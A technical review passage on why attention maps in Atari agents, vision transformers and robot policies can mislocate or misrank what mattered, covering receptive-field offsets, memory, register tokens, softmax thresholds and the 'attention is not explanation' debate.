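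Even with corrected positions, the patch may not land on the object the agent was using. Suppose a paddle is 9 pixels from the left edge. Only columns 0 and 1 have receptive fields that include it, and their centres are at 18 and 26, so the corrected map puts the paddle's patch at least 9 pixels too far to the right. Plain enlargement draws column 0 from 0 to 12, which covers the paddle. A viewer who judged the two maps by how well they fit the objects would choose the uncorrected one here. The corrected map still shows more accurately where a cell's receptive field was, but that field extends 18 pixels in each direction from its centre.

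In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) added an attention module to DQN's convolutional layers. For every cell, they drew a square covering its whole receptive field, with brightness proportional to the cell's attention weight. Where the squares overlap, the brightness adds up. The resulting map has no offset and does not indicate where within the receptive field the information was.

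The picture is biased towards the middle, however. If all 49 weights were equal, the central pixels would lie under 25 squares and the corner pixels under one, so the middle would be 25 times as bright as the corners. Dividing the picture by the one that equal weights produce would remove this bias, but Nikulin and colleagues do not mention doing this.

They also tabulated how nine earlier papers had drawn their maps. Four had used some form of upscaling, and two of them were vague about the exact method. Sorokin and colleagues, who wrote one of the four, enlarged their map through layers shaped like their agent's own. This is closer to drawing receptive fields than to plain stretching, so calling it upscaling is a bit unfair.

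### The width that no resizing removes

A different method of enlargement can move a patch, but it can't show which of a cell's 36 pixels mattered, because the network has already combined them into one vector with one weight.

The pixels of a receptive field do not contribute equally to a cell's value. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much the value changes when each pixel changes slightly. They call the region with a noticeable effect the effective receptive field. (Some authors use this name for the full receptive field in the image.) Pixels near the centre have more influence because more paths through the layers connect them to the cell. In a deep stack of layers, the influence falls off roughly like a bell curve. With $n$ layers of stride 1, the full receptive field grows in proportion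 to $n$, but the effective one grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

The effective field can be much smaller than the receptive field. Luo and colleagues trained a network to label the parts of street scenes. Each cell's receptive field was 505 pixels across, but its effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and nearly 150 afterwards. If DQN's effective fields were similarly small relative to its receptive fields, a cell's block might cover most of what influenced it.

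But DQN has only three layers, which is too few for the influence to concentrate much. We can measure influence by counting paths if we assume all the filter weights are equal, as Luo and colleagues do in their simplest case. Along one axis, $8 \cdot 4 \cdot 3 = 96$ paths lead into a cell. One path starts at a pixel at the end of the receptive field, and four start at a pixel in the middle. The middle 12 of the 36 pixels account for half the paths, so in two dimensions the middle square of 12 by 12 pixels accounts for a quarter.

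For the central cell of the grid, that square is exactly the drawn block, but only a quarter of the paths start inside it. For a corner cell, whose block sits in the corner of its receptive field, only a sixteenth of the paths start inside the block.

These shares are rough because a trained network's filter weights are not equal. In both networks that Luo and colleagues trained, the effective fields widened during training. The measure also describes the effect of a small change in one pixel. Much of an Atari screen may be plain background, so a ball near the edge of a receptive field could still determine most of what the cell contains.

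A narrower receptive field therefore requires a different network. Nikulin and colleagues built one, called Dense, with small windows and strides. Its maps were much crisper than those of their agent with DQN's layers, but it scored lower in all six games. In Space Invaders, Dense averaged 1,549 points and the other agent averaged 9,359.

The comparison is confounded, though, because Dense fitted into memory only if the network summed its cells after applying attention, which discards their positions. When Nikulin and colleagues also trained the agent with DQN's layers using this summation, its average score in Space Invaders fell to 1,847. Dense did slightly better than this version in four of the six games, although the differences are small compared with the spread between runs. The summation seems to account for most of the loss, except in BeamRider, where Dense scored 866 and the version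 with DQN's layers scored 3,356. Small receptive fields may reduce performance less than the headline result suggests.

Small receptive fields also don't guarantee a readable map. In another variant, Nikulin and colleagues placed the attention module directly after DQN's first layer, where each cell's receptive field is 8 pixels wide and the offset is under 2 pixels. The agent scored about as well as before in most games, but they found the maps less coherent, a judgment they made by eye, as they did for the crispness of Dense. Still, if misalignment were the main reason attention maps are hard to read, the first layer's maps should have been among the clearest.

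### What padding changes

Many networks pad the frame, which means that they add a rim of blank values around it before applying the windows. With $P$ blank pixels on each side, the receptive field of cell $m$ starts at $mS - P$, and the number of cells becomes

$$N = \frac{W + 2P - L}{S} + 1$$

If $2P = L - S$, this simplifies to $N = W/S$. Each block is then $S$ pixels wide and has the same centre as its receptive field, so there is no offset anywhere in the map, even though the windows still overlap. Pham and Cangelosi call displacement unavoidable with traditional convolutional networks. This is true of the difference in width but not of the offset.

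Other amounts of padding can produce a different kind of offset. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* notes that if every window has an odd width $k$ and every layer pads by $(k-1)/2$, the receptive fields are centred on pixels 0, $S$, $2S$ and so on, where $S$ is the combined stride. When the map is simply enlarged, the centres of its blocks are $(S-1)/2$ pixels further along each axis. At a combined stride of 16, the whole map is therefore 7.5 pixels too far to the right and 7.5 pixels too low. The correction therefore has to be calculated from the network's actual layers.

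With padding, cells at the border also depend partly on blank values. This seems to have little effect on performance. Nikulin and colleagues trained another attention agent, RS-PPO, with and without padding, and its scores in the six games were broadly similar.

### Two heads shifted in different directions

Pham and Cangelosi support their diagnosis with published pictures of Mott and colleagues' agent. They report that in Space Invaders, one head's attention on the enemies is shifted up and to the left, while another's is shifted down and to the left. In the river game Riverraid, one head's patch lies to the left of a fuel tank, while another head has several patches ranging from the left of the tank to above it. They attribute these shifts to the spatial problem that their formula describes.

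The formula can't explain why two heads disagree. All four heads apply their weights to the same grid, so enlarging their maps shifts them all in the same way. The offset varies a little from cell to cell, but this variation can't put one head's patch above the enemies and another's below them.

We can calculate how large the offset should be from the published layer sizes, though this is not a measurement of the agent. Without padding, Mott and colleagues' two convolutional layers would produce a grid of 24 by 18 cells. The reported grid of 27 by 20 is what "same" padding gives, a common setting that adds just enough blank values for the number of cells to equal the frame size divided by the stride, rounded up.

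Horizontally, the layers add 4 and 2 blank columns, split evenly between the two sides. This centres the receptive field of column $j$ at $8j + 4$ pixels, which is where plain enlargement draws the column. So the horizontal offset is zero, but three of the reported shifts are to the left.

The vertical match is not perfect because the frame's height of 210 pixels is not a multiple of 8. If the extra blank row goes at the bottom, as it does in common software, row $i$ is centred at $8i + 3$ pixels but drawn at about $7.8i + 3.9$. The top row therefore appears about 1 pixel too low and the bottom row about 5 pixels too high.

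Some enlargement software places the centres of the outermost cells on the edge of the frame. If Mott and colleagues used such software, it would add an offset of about 4 pixels at the sides, which would also be the same for every head.

The width of the receptive fields is a more likely explanation. In Mott and colleagues' agent, a cell can receive input from 36 pixels of the current frame in each direction, including the ConvLSTM's window. Away from the borders, a small enemy therefore falls within the receptive fields of cells in 4 or 5 columns and as many rows. Two heads could get information about the same enemy from cells up to 32 pixels apart, one above it and one below. Pham and Cangelosi describe this possibility too, as the "one-to-many problem", and blame both problems for the blurred maps. But better enlargement would not bring these two patches together, because the heads would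 be using different cells.

A head may also have learned to attend to the space beside an enemy, as in the trip-wires that Mott and colleagues describe. A patch that misses the enemy would then be in the correct place.

Pham and Cangelosi compared the pictures by eye and reported no distances, but measuring them could separate these explanations. Someone could paste an enemy into the frame at many known positions, as Mott and colleagues did with the fish, and record how far each head's brightest cell is from it. An error in the drawing would give the same pattern in every head, and it would disappear once each weight was drawn at the centre of its receptive field. If the heads were reading the enemy from different cells, their distances would differ but stay within about 18 pixels in each direction, at least for an enemy that had just appeared. A trip-wire could be further away, and its position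 should depend on which way the enemy was moving.

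## What one position in a feature map contains

Drawing each attention weight at the centre of its cell's receptive field puts the bright patch in the right place, but the vector in that cell may still depend largely on input from outside that patch. It can contain information from an earlier frame, the far side of the screen or, in a transformer, the whole image.

### Four frames in one cell

An agent that takes a stack of frames as input combines them in its first layer. In DQN, each filter in that layer multiplies an 8 by 8 patch of pixels from each of the four frames by its weights and adds the 256 products into one number. The layer therefore outputs a single grid for all four frames, and an attention weight on a cell applies to all of them.

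Pham and Cangelosi noticed the effect in their own agent, whose attention mask follows the trajectory of a moving object, such as the ball in Pong. The trail comes from the stack of input frames, not from enlarging the mask, which displaces nothing because the agent's windows don't overlap. Suppose the ball moves 8 pixels between consecutive frames in the stack. The stack then contains the ball at four places spread over 24 pixels, and the cells at all four can receive high weights. On the newest frame, only one patch covers the ball, and the other three lie on empty background.

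The weights on those three patches are not mistakes and can be faithful, because the ball's older positions show its direction. But the map doesn't show which frame a patch refers to, so a viewer could easily conclude that the agent is attending to an empty spot. The agent receives every fourth frame of the game, so the oldest frame in the stack is only 12 game frames, or about a fifth of a second, behind the newest.

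Pham and Cangelosi also trained a version that takes one frame at a time. If the stack causes the trail, this version should not have one. They describe its masks as similar to the others but do not compare the trails.

### Memory that spreads across the grid

Mott and colleagues' agent has no frame stack, but its ConvLSTM also mixes frames. At each step, the ConvLSTM computes a cell's new contents from a window on the current frame's features and a window on its own output from the previous step, so the cell also receives what its neighbours contained a step earlier.

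A cell can draw on 36 pixels of the current frame in each direction, and neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart. For the ConvLSTM, Mott and colleagues list only one window size, three cells wide, and do not say whether it also applies to the previous output. If it does, the cell receives the previous outputs of three neighbouring columns, which together depend on 52 pixels of the previous frame. Each further step back adds 8 pixels on either side, so the cell can draw on a width of

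$$w_k = 36 + 16k$$

pixels of the frame $k$ steps ago. After eight steps this is 164 pixels. A cell in the middle of the grid can then contain information from all but 2 of the screen's 160 pixel columns. Reaching the full height of 210 pixels takes about eleven steps, and a cell at the left edge needs about eighteen to be affected by the right edge. At four game frames per step, eight steps are about half a second of play. If the window on the previous output covered only one cell, the width would stay at 36 pixels however far back we went.

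This arithmetic gives the possible influence, which can be larger than the actual influence in a trained agent. If information can move one cell left, stay put or move one cell right at each step, it can take 6,561 paths over eight steps. Only one path ends eight cells to the left, while 72% end within two cells of the start. If all the filter weights were equal, most of what a cell retained from eight steps ago would therefore come from nearby. The ConvLSTM also multiplies its old memory by a learned factor between 0 and 1 at every step. After eight steps, a factor of 0.9 leaves 43% of the memory, and a factor of 0.5 leaves only 0.4%.

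Mott and colleagues blurred only the last frame and left the memory of earlier frames unchanged, so their test can't show how much old information the cells hold. Measuring that would require blurring a spot several steps earlier, feeding in the later frames unchanged, and recording which cells differ at the end.

Such a measurement would also be relevant to the argument by Liu and colleagues, which did not explain how misplaced patches lead to misjudged moments. Memory could be part of the explanation. If a bright cell at step 120 mostly holds information from step 112, its weight refers to the wrong moment as well as the wrong place. But a shift of a few steps would matter little to someone comparing the start of an episode with its end, so memory can explain at most part of a bad ranking.

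### Changing the pixels outside the highlighted box

The closest direct measurement of what a highlighted region depends on comes from image classifiers. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that recognise a bird by comparing each cell of a feature map with learned reference vectors, called prototypical parts. A part might correspond to a striped wing. The software enlarges the resulting grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the top 10% of values. The user takes the box to be the wing that the network recognised.

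If the box is right, changing the rest of the photograph should not affect the similarity inside it. Sacha and colleagues tested this by taking the part with the highest similarity and altering only pixels outside its box. They used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the pixels in whatever direction lowers the similarity most, for 40 rounds with a cap on the total change. With $b(x)$ for the box in the original image $x$, $g(x)$ for the highest similarity anywhere in it, and $\bar x$ for the altered image, they calculated the change in location and the change in activation, averaged over the test images:

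$$\text{PLC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\,\frac{|b(x) \cap b(\bar x)|}{|b(x) \cup b(\bar x)|}, \qquad \text{PAC} = \mathbb{E}\,\frac{g(x) - g(\bar x)}{g(x)}$$

PLC is 0 if the box stays where it was and 1 if the new box doesn't touch the old one. A PAC of 0.25 means the highest similarity fell by a quarter. A third measure, the rank change (PRC), counts how many additional parts from other species come to rank above the original one.

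Sacha and colleagues also proposed a training method meant to make the similarity maps depend less on what lies outside the boxes. The network processes each image twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out, and is penalized if the two similarity maps differ. They combined this with masking augmentation, which covers random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise. The table gives their results for four networks on bird photographs, before and after the best version of this training, with PLC and PAC in percent.

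| Network | PLC | PAC | PRC | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 → 8.5 | 23.7 → 1.7 | 13.5 → 1.6 | 76.4 → 76.5 |
| TesNet | 16.0 → 9.0 | 3.4 → 0.1 | 2.9 → 0.4 | 81.6 → 82.6 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 → 20.7 | 6.5 → 1.7 | 12.7 → 6.2 | 82.5 → 82.9 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 → 30.0 | 11.2 → 8.4 | 4.5 → 4.1 | 80.8 → 81.2 |

PAC is the easiest of the three measures to interpret because the highest similarity starts inside the box and can fall only if pixels outside the box affect what is inside. PRC can also rise because the altered pixels resemble parts of other species, which is unrelated to the box.

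The size of the problem varies widely between networks of similar accuracy. The similarity fell by almost a quarter in ProtoPNet but by only 3.4% in TesNet. The gains from the new training vary too. ProtoPool hardly improved, which Sacha and colleagues suggest may be because its similarity function is already designed to produce salient explanations. That seems to conflict with its PLC, which was the worst of the four networks before the training.

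For ProtoPNet, masking augmentation alone reduced PAC from 23.7% to 5.0% on bird photographs, and accuracy rose slightly. On car photographs, masking alone barely changed PAC (28.4% to 28.3%), but masking and the penalty together reduced it to 1.3%. The penalty increases training time by about 40%, so it would be useful to know in advance when masking is enough.

An attention agent could fail the same test, because it also has a coarse grid that researchers enlarge and lay over the image. But the classifiers' scores don't apply to agents. Projected gradient descent looks for the most damaging change, and a game may never produce anything like it. The classifiers are also much deeper than most Atari agents, so their receptive fields can be much larger. ProtoPNet had a PAC of only 7.0% when Sacha and colleagues built it on VGG16, and they think VGG16's narrower receptive field is the likely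 reason. In DQN, a cell can't respond at all to pixels outside its 36 by 36 square. An agent with a ConvLSTM has the same limit for the current frame but a much looser one for earlier frames, so a test on such an agent would have to alter those too.

The test would also need to change to work with soft attention, because each softmax weight depends on the whole image. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the first cell a weight of 0.67. If someone alters the pixels under the third cell so that its score rises to 3, the first cell's weight drops to 0.24, although the first cell's contents have not changed. A fair test for an agent would therefore compare the scores before the softmax and the values that the cells pass on, but no one seems to have run such a test.

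### Tokens that mix at every layer

In a convolutional network, a cell can only contain information from within a limited distance, but a transformer has no such limit. It cuts an image into square patches, or a text into words and pieces of words, and turns each into a vector called a token. In every layer, self-attention adds to each token a weighted average computed from all the tokens, so a token can receive information from the opposite corner of the image in a single layer. Researchers still usually draw the token's weight over the patch it started from.

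In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined whether a token's vector still identifies the original token after many layers. They used BERT, a language model with 12 layers, and texts averaging 58 tokens. They trained a linear map to recover the original token from its vector in a given layer, choosing among the tokens of the same text. Even at the last layer, the map recovered 93% of the tokens.

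They then measured how much each original token influences a vector. If $e_j$ is the vector at position $j$ in some layer and $x_i$ is the original token at position $i$, the contribution of $x_i$ is

$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

The numerator is the effect on the vector of a small change in $x_i$, and the denominator adds up the effects of all the tokens. After the first layer, a token's median contribution to its own position was 30.6%. It fell to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the position's own token in 30% of positions.

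These results are compatible because a token can be recognisable from its vector even when other tokens have most of the influence on that vector. The 10.7% is also well above the 1.7% that each of the 58 tokens would contribute if all contributed equally. Brunner and colleagues also found that most of the mixing was local, with the nearest words contributing the most in every layer. On balance, a weight on a token in BERT points to roughly the right part of the text, but not to that word alone.

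BERT learned to mix information mostly between nearby words, perhaps because neighbouring words matter most in language, but this pattern may not hold for images or games. An agent playing Pong, for example, may benefit from combining information about the ball with information about a paddle on the other side of the screen. Tracing attention back through the layers can account for some of this mixing, but a map of one layer's weights does not.

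### Attention on empty background

In large vision transformers, some tokens lose much of the information about their own patch. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, investigated why attention maps from these models often have bright spots on plain background. In the model DINOv2, most tokens had a norm (vector length) below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These outliers occurred mostly on patches that looked like their neighbours, such as those in a stretch of sky.

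Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models to predict different kinds of information from the outliers and from ordinary tokens. The models predicted a token's position in the image correctly for 41.7% of ordinary tokens and 22.8% of outliers. The outliers were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their patch, but far better for identifying what the whole image showed. A linear model given one randomly chosen token classified the type of aircraft correctly in 79.1% of images if the token was an outlier and in 17.1% if it was ordinary.

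"Vision Transformers Need Registers" concludes that the model reuses tokens from redundant patches to store information about the whole image. A bright spot on the sky can therefore be correctly placed on the map but have little to do with the sky. Ordinary tokens also contain some information from beyond their own patches. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a single ordinary token was enough to identify the correct category 65.8% of the time.

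Their remedy was to give the model a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't belong to any patch. When they trained models with registers, the outliers disappeared from the image tokens and the maps became smoother. The score of a method that finds objects from a model's features rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on one set of photographs with DINOv2, but fell slightly with another model, OpenCLIP. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the same kind of outliers in a model with 7 billion parameters, and four registers removed them too. Retraining may not be necessary, since *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a small set of neurons and reduces them in models that are already trained by adding a register only when the model is run.

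Of six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had outliers, so a small transformer agent may not have any. But *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) defines outliers as the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model, so every model has some by that definition.

A bright spot on the background can also mean that the model is using almost nothing from it. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head has to assign weight even when no token is useful. Tokens that collect this weight are called attention sinks. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found them in models that answer questions about images. Certain image tokens received high attention at the same fixed positions whichever word the model was processing, and removing them did not significantly affect the answers. Brunner and colleagues had found a similar pattern in BERT, where the marker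 between two sentences receives high attention in the middle layers. When they removed the component of the weights that can't affect the output, that peak disappeared.

In an attention map, a token that stores a summary of the image and a token that serves as an attention sink both appear as a bright spot on an irrelevant patch. Telling them apart requires changing or removing the token and observing the effect.

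### Robot policies

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Acting through Registers*, studied FastWAM, which adapts a video-generating transformer to control a robot. One part of the model represents the scene as a 7-by-14 grid of tokens, and another attends to those tokens to produce actions. In the middle and later layers, a few tokens had norms about ten times as large as the rest, at positions that recurred across scenes.

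Zhang and colleagues hid one token at a time from the part that produces actions and measured how far the predicted action moved. If $A$ is the predicted action, $\mathcal{M}$ is the normal attention mask and $\mathcal{M}^{(-j)}$ is the same mask with token $j$ hidden, the sensitivity to that token is

$$I_j = \lVert A(\mathcal{M}) - A(\mathcal{M}^{(-j)}) \rVert$$

The outlier typically ranked around 15th of the 98 tokens. Tokens on task-relevant objects often ranked higher, but the outlier had a steady effect even when its patch showed little of relevance. Zhang and colleagues call its role "partially decoupled" from its location and warn against treating it as an attention sink or as the only carrier of information about the action. Because information has already mixed across the tokens, hiding one in this test may change little if others contain the same information, so low sensitivity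 doesn't show that the patch was irrelevant.

With registers alone, FastWAM still had outliers in its final layers, and its success rate rose only from 53.6% to 54.2%. The outliers largely disappeared once Zhang and colleagues also trained the image tokens to keep predicting the visible scene. With this training, a version whose action part attended to four registers and no image tokens succeeded 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a version that used image tokens and no registers. The registers have no position in the image, so an attention map would have nothing to display for the first version.

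*RetoVLA* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a vision-language-action model, a type of robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction. The model's registers received high attention in both successful and failed attempts, and replacing them with random noise significantly reduced the success rate. With the registers available, the model attended less to featureless areas such as tables and walls.

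Positions in time can also receive high attention. The policy π0.5 plans a short sequence of actions at once, and the first and last actions receive a lot of attention. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) found that these two actions are not sinks, because their contents affect the output. But the robot's success depended far less on them than on the actions in between, which received less attention.

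Attention maps from robot policies can still pick out the relevant parts of an image. *VLA-Trace* (2026) found that the most attended patches in π0.5 and another policy, OpenVLA, consistently overlapped with the robot and the objects it was handling. In a task with a stove and a moka pot, attention moved from the stove to the pot as the robot finished the first part. This is good evidence that the tokens still contain information from their patches, though overlap can't show how much else they contain. *Look Before Acting* (2026) reports that attention in the early layers is a reliable guide to the relevant parts of the image, which fits the finding by Brunner and colleagues that mixing increases with depth. However, these are the early layers of the policy, and if the image has already passed through a separate vision transformer, its tokens are mixed before they reach the first of them.

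These policies learn mainly by imitating recorded robot actions. No published study seems to have measured how much of a token's content still comes from its own patch in transformer agents trained by reinforcement learning, or whether background tokens attract attention in these agents as they do in large vision models. The masking test that Zhang and colleagues used would work on such an agent with little modification and could be run on every frame of an episode.

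## Why a threshold on attention does not pick out critical time points

A threshold on attention could miss the critical time points even if every cell lined up exactly with the pixels. How it fails depends on whether the softmax runs over the cells of one frame, the steps of a finished episode, or the tokens of a recorded trajectory.

### Weights within a single frame

In the agent of Mott and colleagues, the 540 attention weights of each head add up to one in every frame. The total is the same when a bullet is about to hit the ship as when the screen is almost empty, so total attention can't rank frames.

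Someone could rank the frames by their largest weight instead, or by the entropy of the weights,

$$H = -\sum_i \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i$$

which is 0 if one cell has all the weight and about 6.3 if all 540 cells share it equally. Both numbers vary from frame to frame, but they measure how concentrated the attention is. Suppose a head in Ms. Pac-Man gives a score of 8 to any cell with a ghost in it and 0 to all others. If there is one ghost, its cell has a weight of 0.85. If there are four, each has a weight of 0.24. The frame with four ghosts is probably the more dangerous one, but a threshold of 0.5 would discard it and keep the other.

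Attention sometimes concentrates around a decision. In the Breakout trip-wire that Mott and colleagues describe, it narrows to a line shortly before the paddle has to move, so a high peak in that head might mark such moments fairly well. But they also found that some heads are sharply peaked while others are diffuse in the same frame, so four heads can give four different rankings of time points. A low peak also doesn't prove that a frame contributed little, because, as they point out, a diffuse head can still pass on useful information if the agent stores different objects in different channels of the answer.

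The map also doesn't show what the agent remembers, even though the queries come from that memory. When Mott and colleagues trained a version with the same queries in every frame, the median score over seven games fell from 541.1% to 274.7%, although the score in Seaquest rose. In most of these games, then, memory strongly influences where the agent attends. If an agent registers at step 100 that its oxygen is low and surfaces at step 130, the map for step 130 may show only the water above the submarine, and it doesn't indicate that step 100 mattered.

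In *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, George (2021) replaced this LSTM with a transformer, which also applies attention to earlier steps. The new agent played well, but its attention maps "did not explain agent's actions well enough". George then switched to a design based on a vision transformer and reported better maps.

### Weights over the steps of an episode

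A return predictor takes a finished episode and estimates its return. In one common design, a recurrent network computes a hidden state $h_t$ from each step $x_t$ and the previous hidden state. A softmax over the steps then gives each hidden state a weight, and the network predicts the return from the weighted average. The weights can be compared across steps, but each one applies to a hidden state, which also contains information from all earlier steps.

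A very simple recurrent network shows the consequence. If $h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + x_t$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the weighted average becomes

$$\sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_s \beta_s x_s, \qquad \beta_s = \sum_{t \ge s} \alpha_t \lambda^{t-s}$$

where $\beta_s$ is the weight that step $s$ really has in the average. Suppose the episode has 200 steps, $\lambda$ is 0.98, and the last hidden state has all the attention. Step 150 then has an attention weight of 0 but a real weight of $0.98^{50}$, or 0.36. With a shorter memory, such as $\lambda = 0.5$, the real weight is negligible after ten steps, and the attention weights are a decent guide.

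The problem can be worse than in this example because a trained recurrent network learns what information to keep. It could keep information about the decisive hit at step 150 almost unchanged until the end of the episode and put all its attention on the final state. The prediction would be right, but a threshold would select step 200. The error is always towards later steps, unless the network also reads the episode backwards.

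This spread doesn't happen if the weights multiply the input steps before the network combines them. Setting the weight of step 150 to zero then removes that step from the predictor's input and leaves the others unchanged. Guo and colleagues describe attention in this form. Liu and colleagues took their attention baseline from that paper, but the source they cite for it is a 2015 translation model that applies its weights to hidden states, so the spread may affect the baseline.

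Weighting the inputs still doesn't make the weights faithful because, as Guo and colleagues argued, the predictor has its own parameters and can undo the weighting. For example, if it multiplies a step weighted 0.1 by 20 and one weighted 0.5 by 1, the step with the lower weight has four times the effect.

### The same score in episodes of different lengths

Softmax weights also depend on how many steps compete for them. Suppose a model gives every critical step a score of 3 and every other step a score of 0. In an episode with $n$ steps, $k$ of them critical, each critical step has the weight

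$$\alpha = \frac{e^3}{k e^3 + (n-k)}$$

In the datasets of Liu and colleagues, Pong episodes have 200 steps, Seaquest episodes average about 2,652, and successful episodes in Grid World, a small maze, average about 32. These lengths give the following weights.

| Episode | Critical steps | Weight of each critical step | Weight of each other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 200 steps | 1 | 0.092 | 0.0046 |
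| Pong, 200 steps | 10 | 0.051 | 0.0026 |
| Seaquest, 2,652 steps | 1 | 0.0075 | 0.0004 |
| Grid World, 32 steps | 1 | 0.39 | 0.020 |

A threshold of 0.06 works for the first Pong episode but marks no steps in the second or in Seaquest. A threshold of 0.006 happens to work for all three by a small margin, but it marks every step of the Grid World episode. No fixed threshold works for all four, because an ordinary step in Grid World has a higher weight than the critical step in Seaquest.

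This part of the problem is easy to fix. Softmax preserves the order of the scores within an episode, and a threshold at twice the average weight, $2/n$, separates the steps correctly in all four rows. Another option is to take the 30 highest-ranked steps, as Liu and colleagues do when they attack an agent, but this selects 30 steps even if only one mattered.

Even after this fix, softmax weights don't indicate how high the scores were overall, so they can't show whether an episode had any decisive moment. Real scores are also noisy. If the scores of ordinary steps follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an average of 0.3 ordinary steps per Pong episode and almost 4 per Seaquest episode score above 3 by chance. Longer episodes therefore produce more false alarms, whichever baseline the threshold is set against.

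### Weights in models of whole trajectories

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer on recorded play to predict the next action. Each time step becomes three tokens, one each for the state, the action and the return-to-go (the reward still to come). To make the model play, the user sets the return-to-go to a desired score, and the model produces actions that fit that score.

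The version for Atari has six layers with eight heads each and receives the last 50 steps in Pong and the last 30 in the other games. When it chooses an action with a full window in Pong, the newest state token has weights on 149 tokens in each of 48 heads, or 7,152 weights for 50 time steps. Ranking the steps requires reducing these weights to one number per step, and the ranking depends on how this is done. If the three tokens of one step have weights of 0.05 each and those of another have 0.12, 0.01 and 0.01, the first step ranks higher by sum and the second by maximum.

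Some ways of combining the weights are also biased toward early tokens, because each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. If all 150 tokens in a window divided their attention equally among the tokens available to them, the first token would receive a total of $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{150}$, or about 5.6, and the last would receive $\tfrac1{150}$. Summing the attention each token receives would therefore give the first token a score more than 800 times that of the last, even in a model that had learned nothing.

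The window is a stricter limit, because the model cannot attend to any step outside it. A 50-step window covers a quarter of a 200-step episode, and a 30-step window covers about 1% of an average Seaquest episode in the data of Liu and colleagues. When a model with a 50-step window chooses its action at step 190, step 40 gets no weight, however much it affected the outcome.

Even inside the window, the model uses the weights to predict an action. The return is part of the input, so the model can make this prediction without identifying what caused the return. Chen and colleagues tested what the earlier steps contribute by training a version that receives only the current step. On a scale where 100 is a professional player's score, this version scored 2.5 in Pong and 73.9 in Breakout, compared with 106.1 and 267.5 for the version that also receives earlier steps. They hypothesize that the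 earlier steps help the model identify which policy generated the recorded actions. If this is right, a step can receive a high weight because it is typical of a certain policy, even if it had no influence on the return.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, Janner, Li and Levine (2021) divided the trajectory more finely. Their Trajectory Transformer uses one token for each number in the state and the action, plus one each for the reward and the reward-to-go. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state numbers and 3 action numbers, this comes to 16 tokens per step. The model has four layers with four heads each, receives five steps at a time, and learns to predict every token from those before it. Most of its attention weights are therefore used to predict values such as the angle of a joint.

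Janner and colleagues showed two attention patterns from this model, one from a head in the first layer and one from a head in the third. In one pattern, predictions depend almost entirely on the previous step, so a threshold would always select that step, whatever happened in it. In the other, each state dimension depends on the same dimension at several earlier steps, and actions depend more on past actions than on past states. Neither pattern has an obvious connection with the return.

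A model of this kind can do without attention to the more distant past, so the second pattern doesn't show that the model needs those earlier steps. Janner and colleagues also trained a version that could attend to only one past step, and on a simulated humanoid it predicted about as well as the full model. The longer window became more useful when they hid each number in the state with a probability of 50%. They displayed the heads for Hopper but ran this comparison on the humanoid, so the comparison doesn't show that the second head was redundant.

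The Trajectory Transformer's attention weights also cover only part of how it chooses an action. The model generates possible continuations up to 15 steps long, keeps up to 256 candidates at a time, and selects those with the highest predicted reward. It uses attention to make the predictions within each candidate, but not to compare candidates.

In both models, as in the recurrent predictor, a weight on step 40 may partly reflect information from step 30, because after the first layer a token also contains information from earlier tokens. This mixing also occurs in the language model that Brunner and colleagues studied.

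### Do the weights measure influence at all?

Researchers in language processing have disputed whether attention weights explain a model's output in the first place. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, ran two kinds of experiment on a variety of language tasks. They compared the learned weights with gradient-based measures of each word's importance and found that the two were often uncorrelated. They then searched for other weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. If $\alpha$ stands for the learned weights, $\tilde\alpha$ for the alternative ones, $\hat y$ for the prediction and $d$ for a measure of difference, the search has roughly this form:

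$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\; d(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat y(\tilde\alpha) - \hat y(\alpha)| \le \epsilon$$

"Attention is not Explanation" reports that very different attention weights can give equivalent predictions. If the same were true of a return predictor, steps 20 and 150, for example, could swap weights without changing the predicted return, so a threshold could select either step.

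Recurrent networks make such exchanges of attention weight easier because their hidden states overlap. If the states at steps 120 and 121 are nearly the same, moving weight from one to the other barely changes the output and does little harm to a ranking of moments. An exchange between steps 150 and 200 would do much more harm, and it is possible if the network has carried the relevant information forward.

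In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and treated each weight as a free number. The trained model might never produce the alternative weights for any text. They also reject the assumption that an explanation has to be the only possible one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the learned weights are arbitrary by giving fixed weights to a much simpler network, which processes each word separately. If the learned weights were arbitrary, they should work no better in this network than alternative weights. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the alternative weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. The learned weights therefore contain some information about which words matter. Since the simple network doesn't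 mix the words, this also suggests that a weight on a hidden state reflects something about the word at that position.

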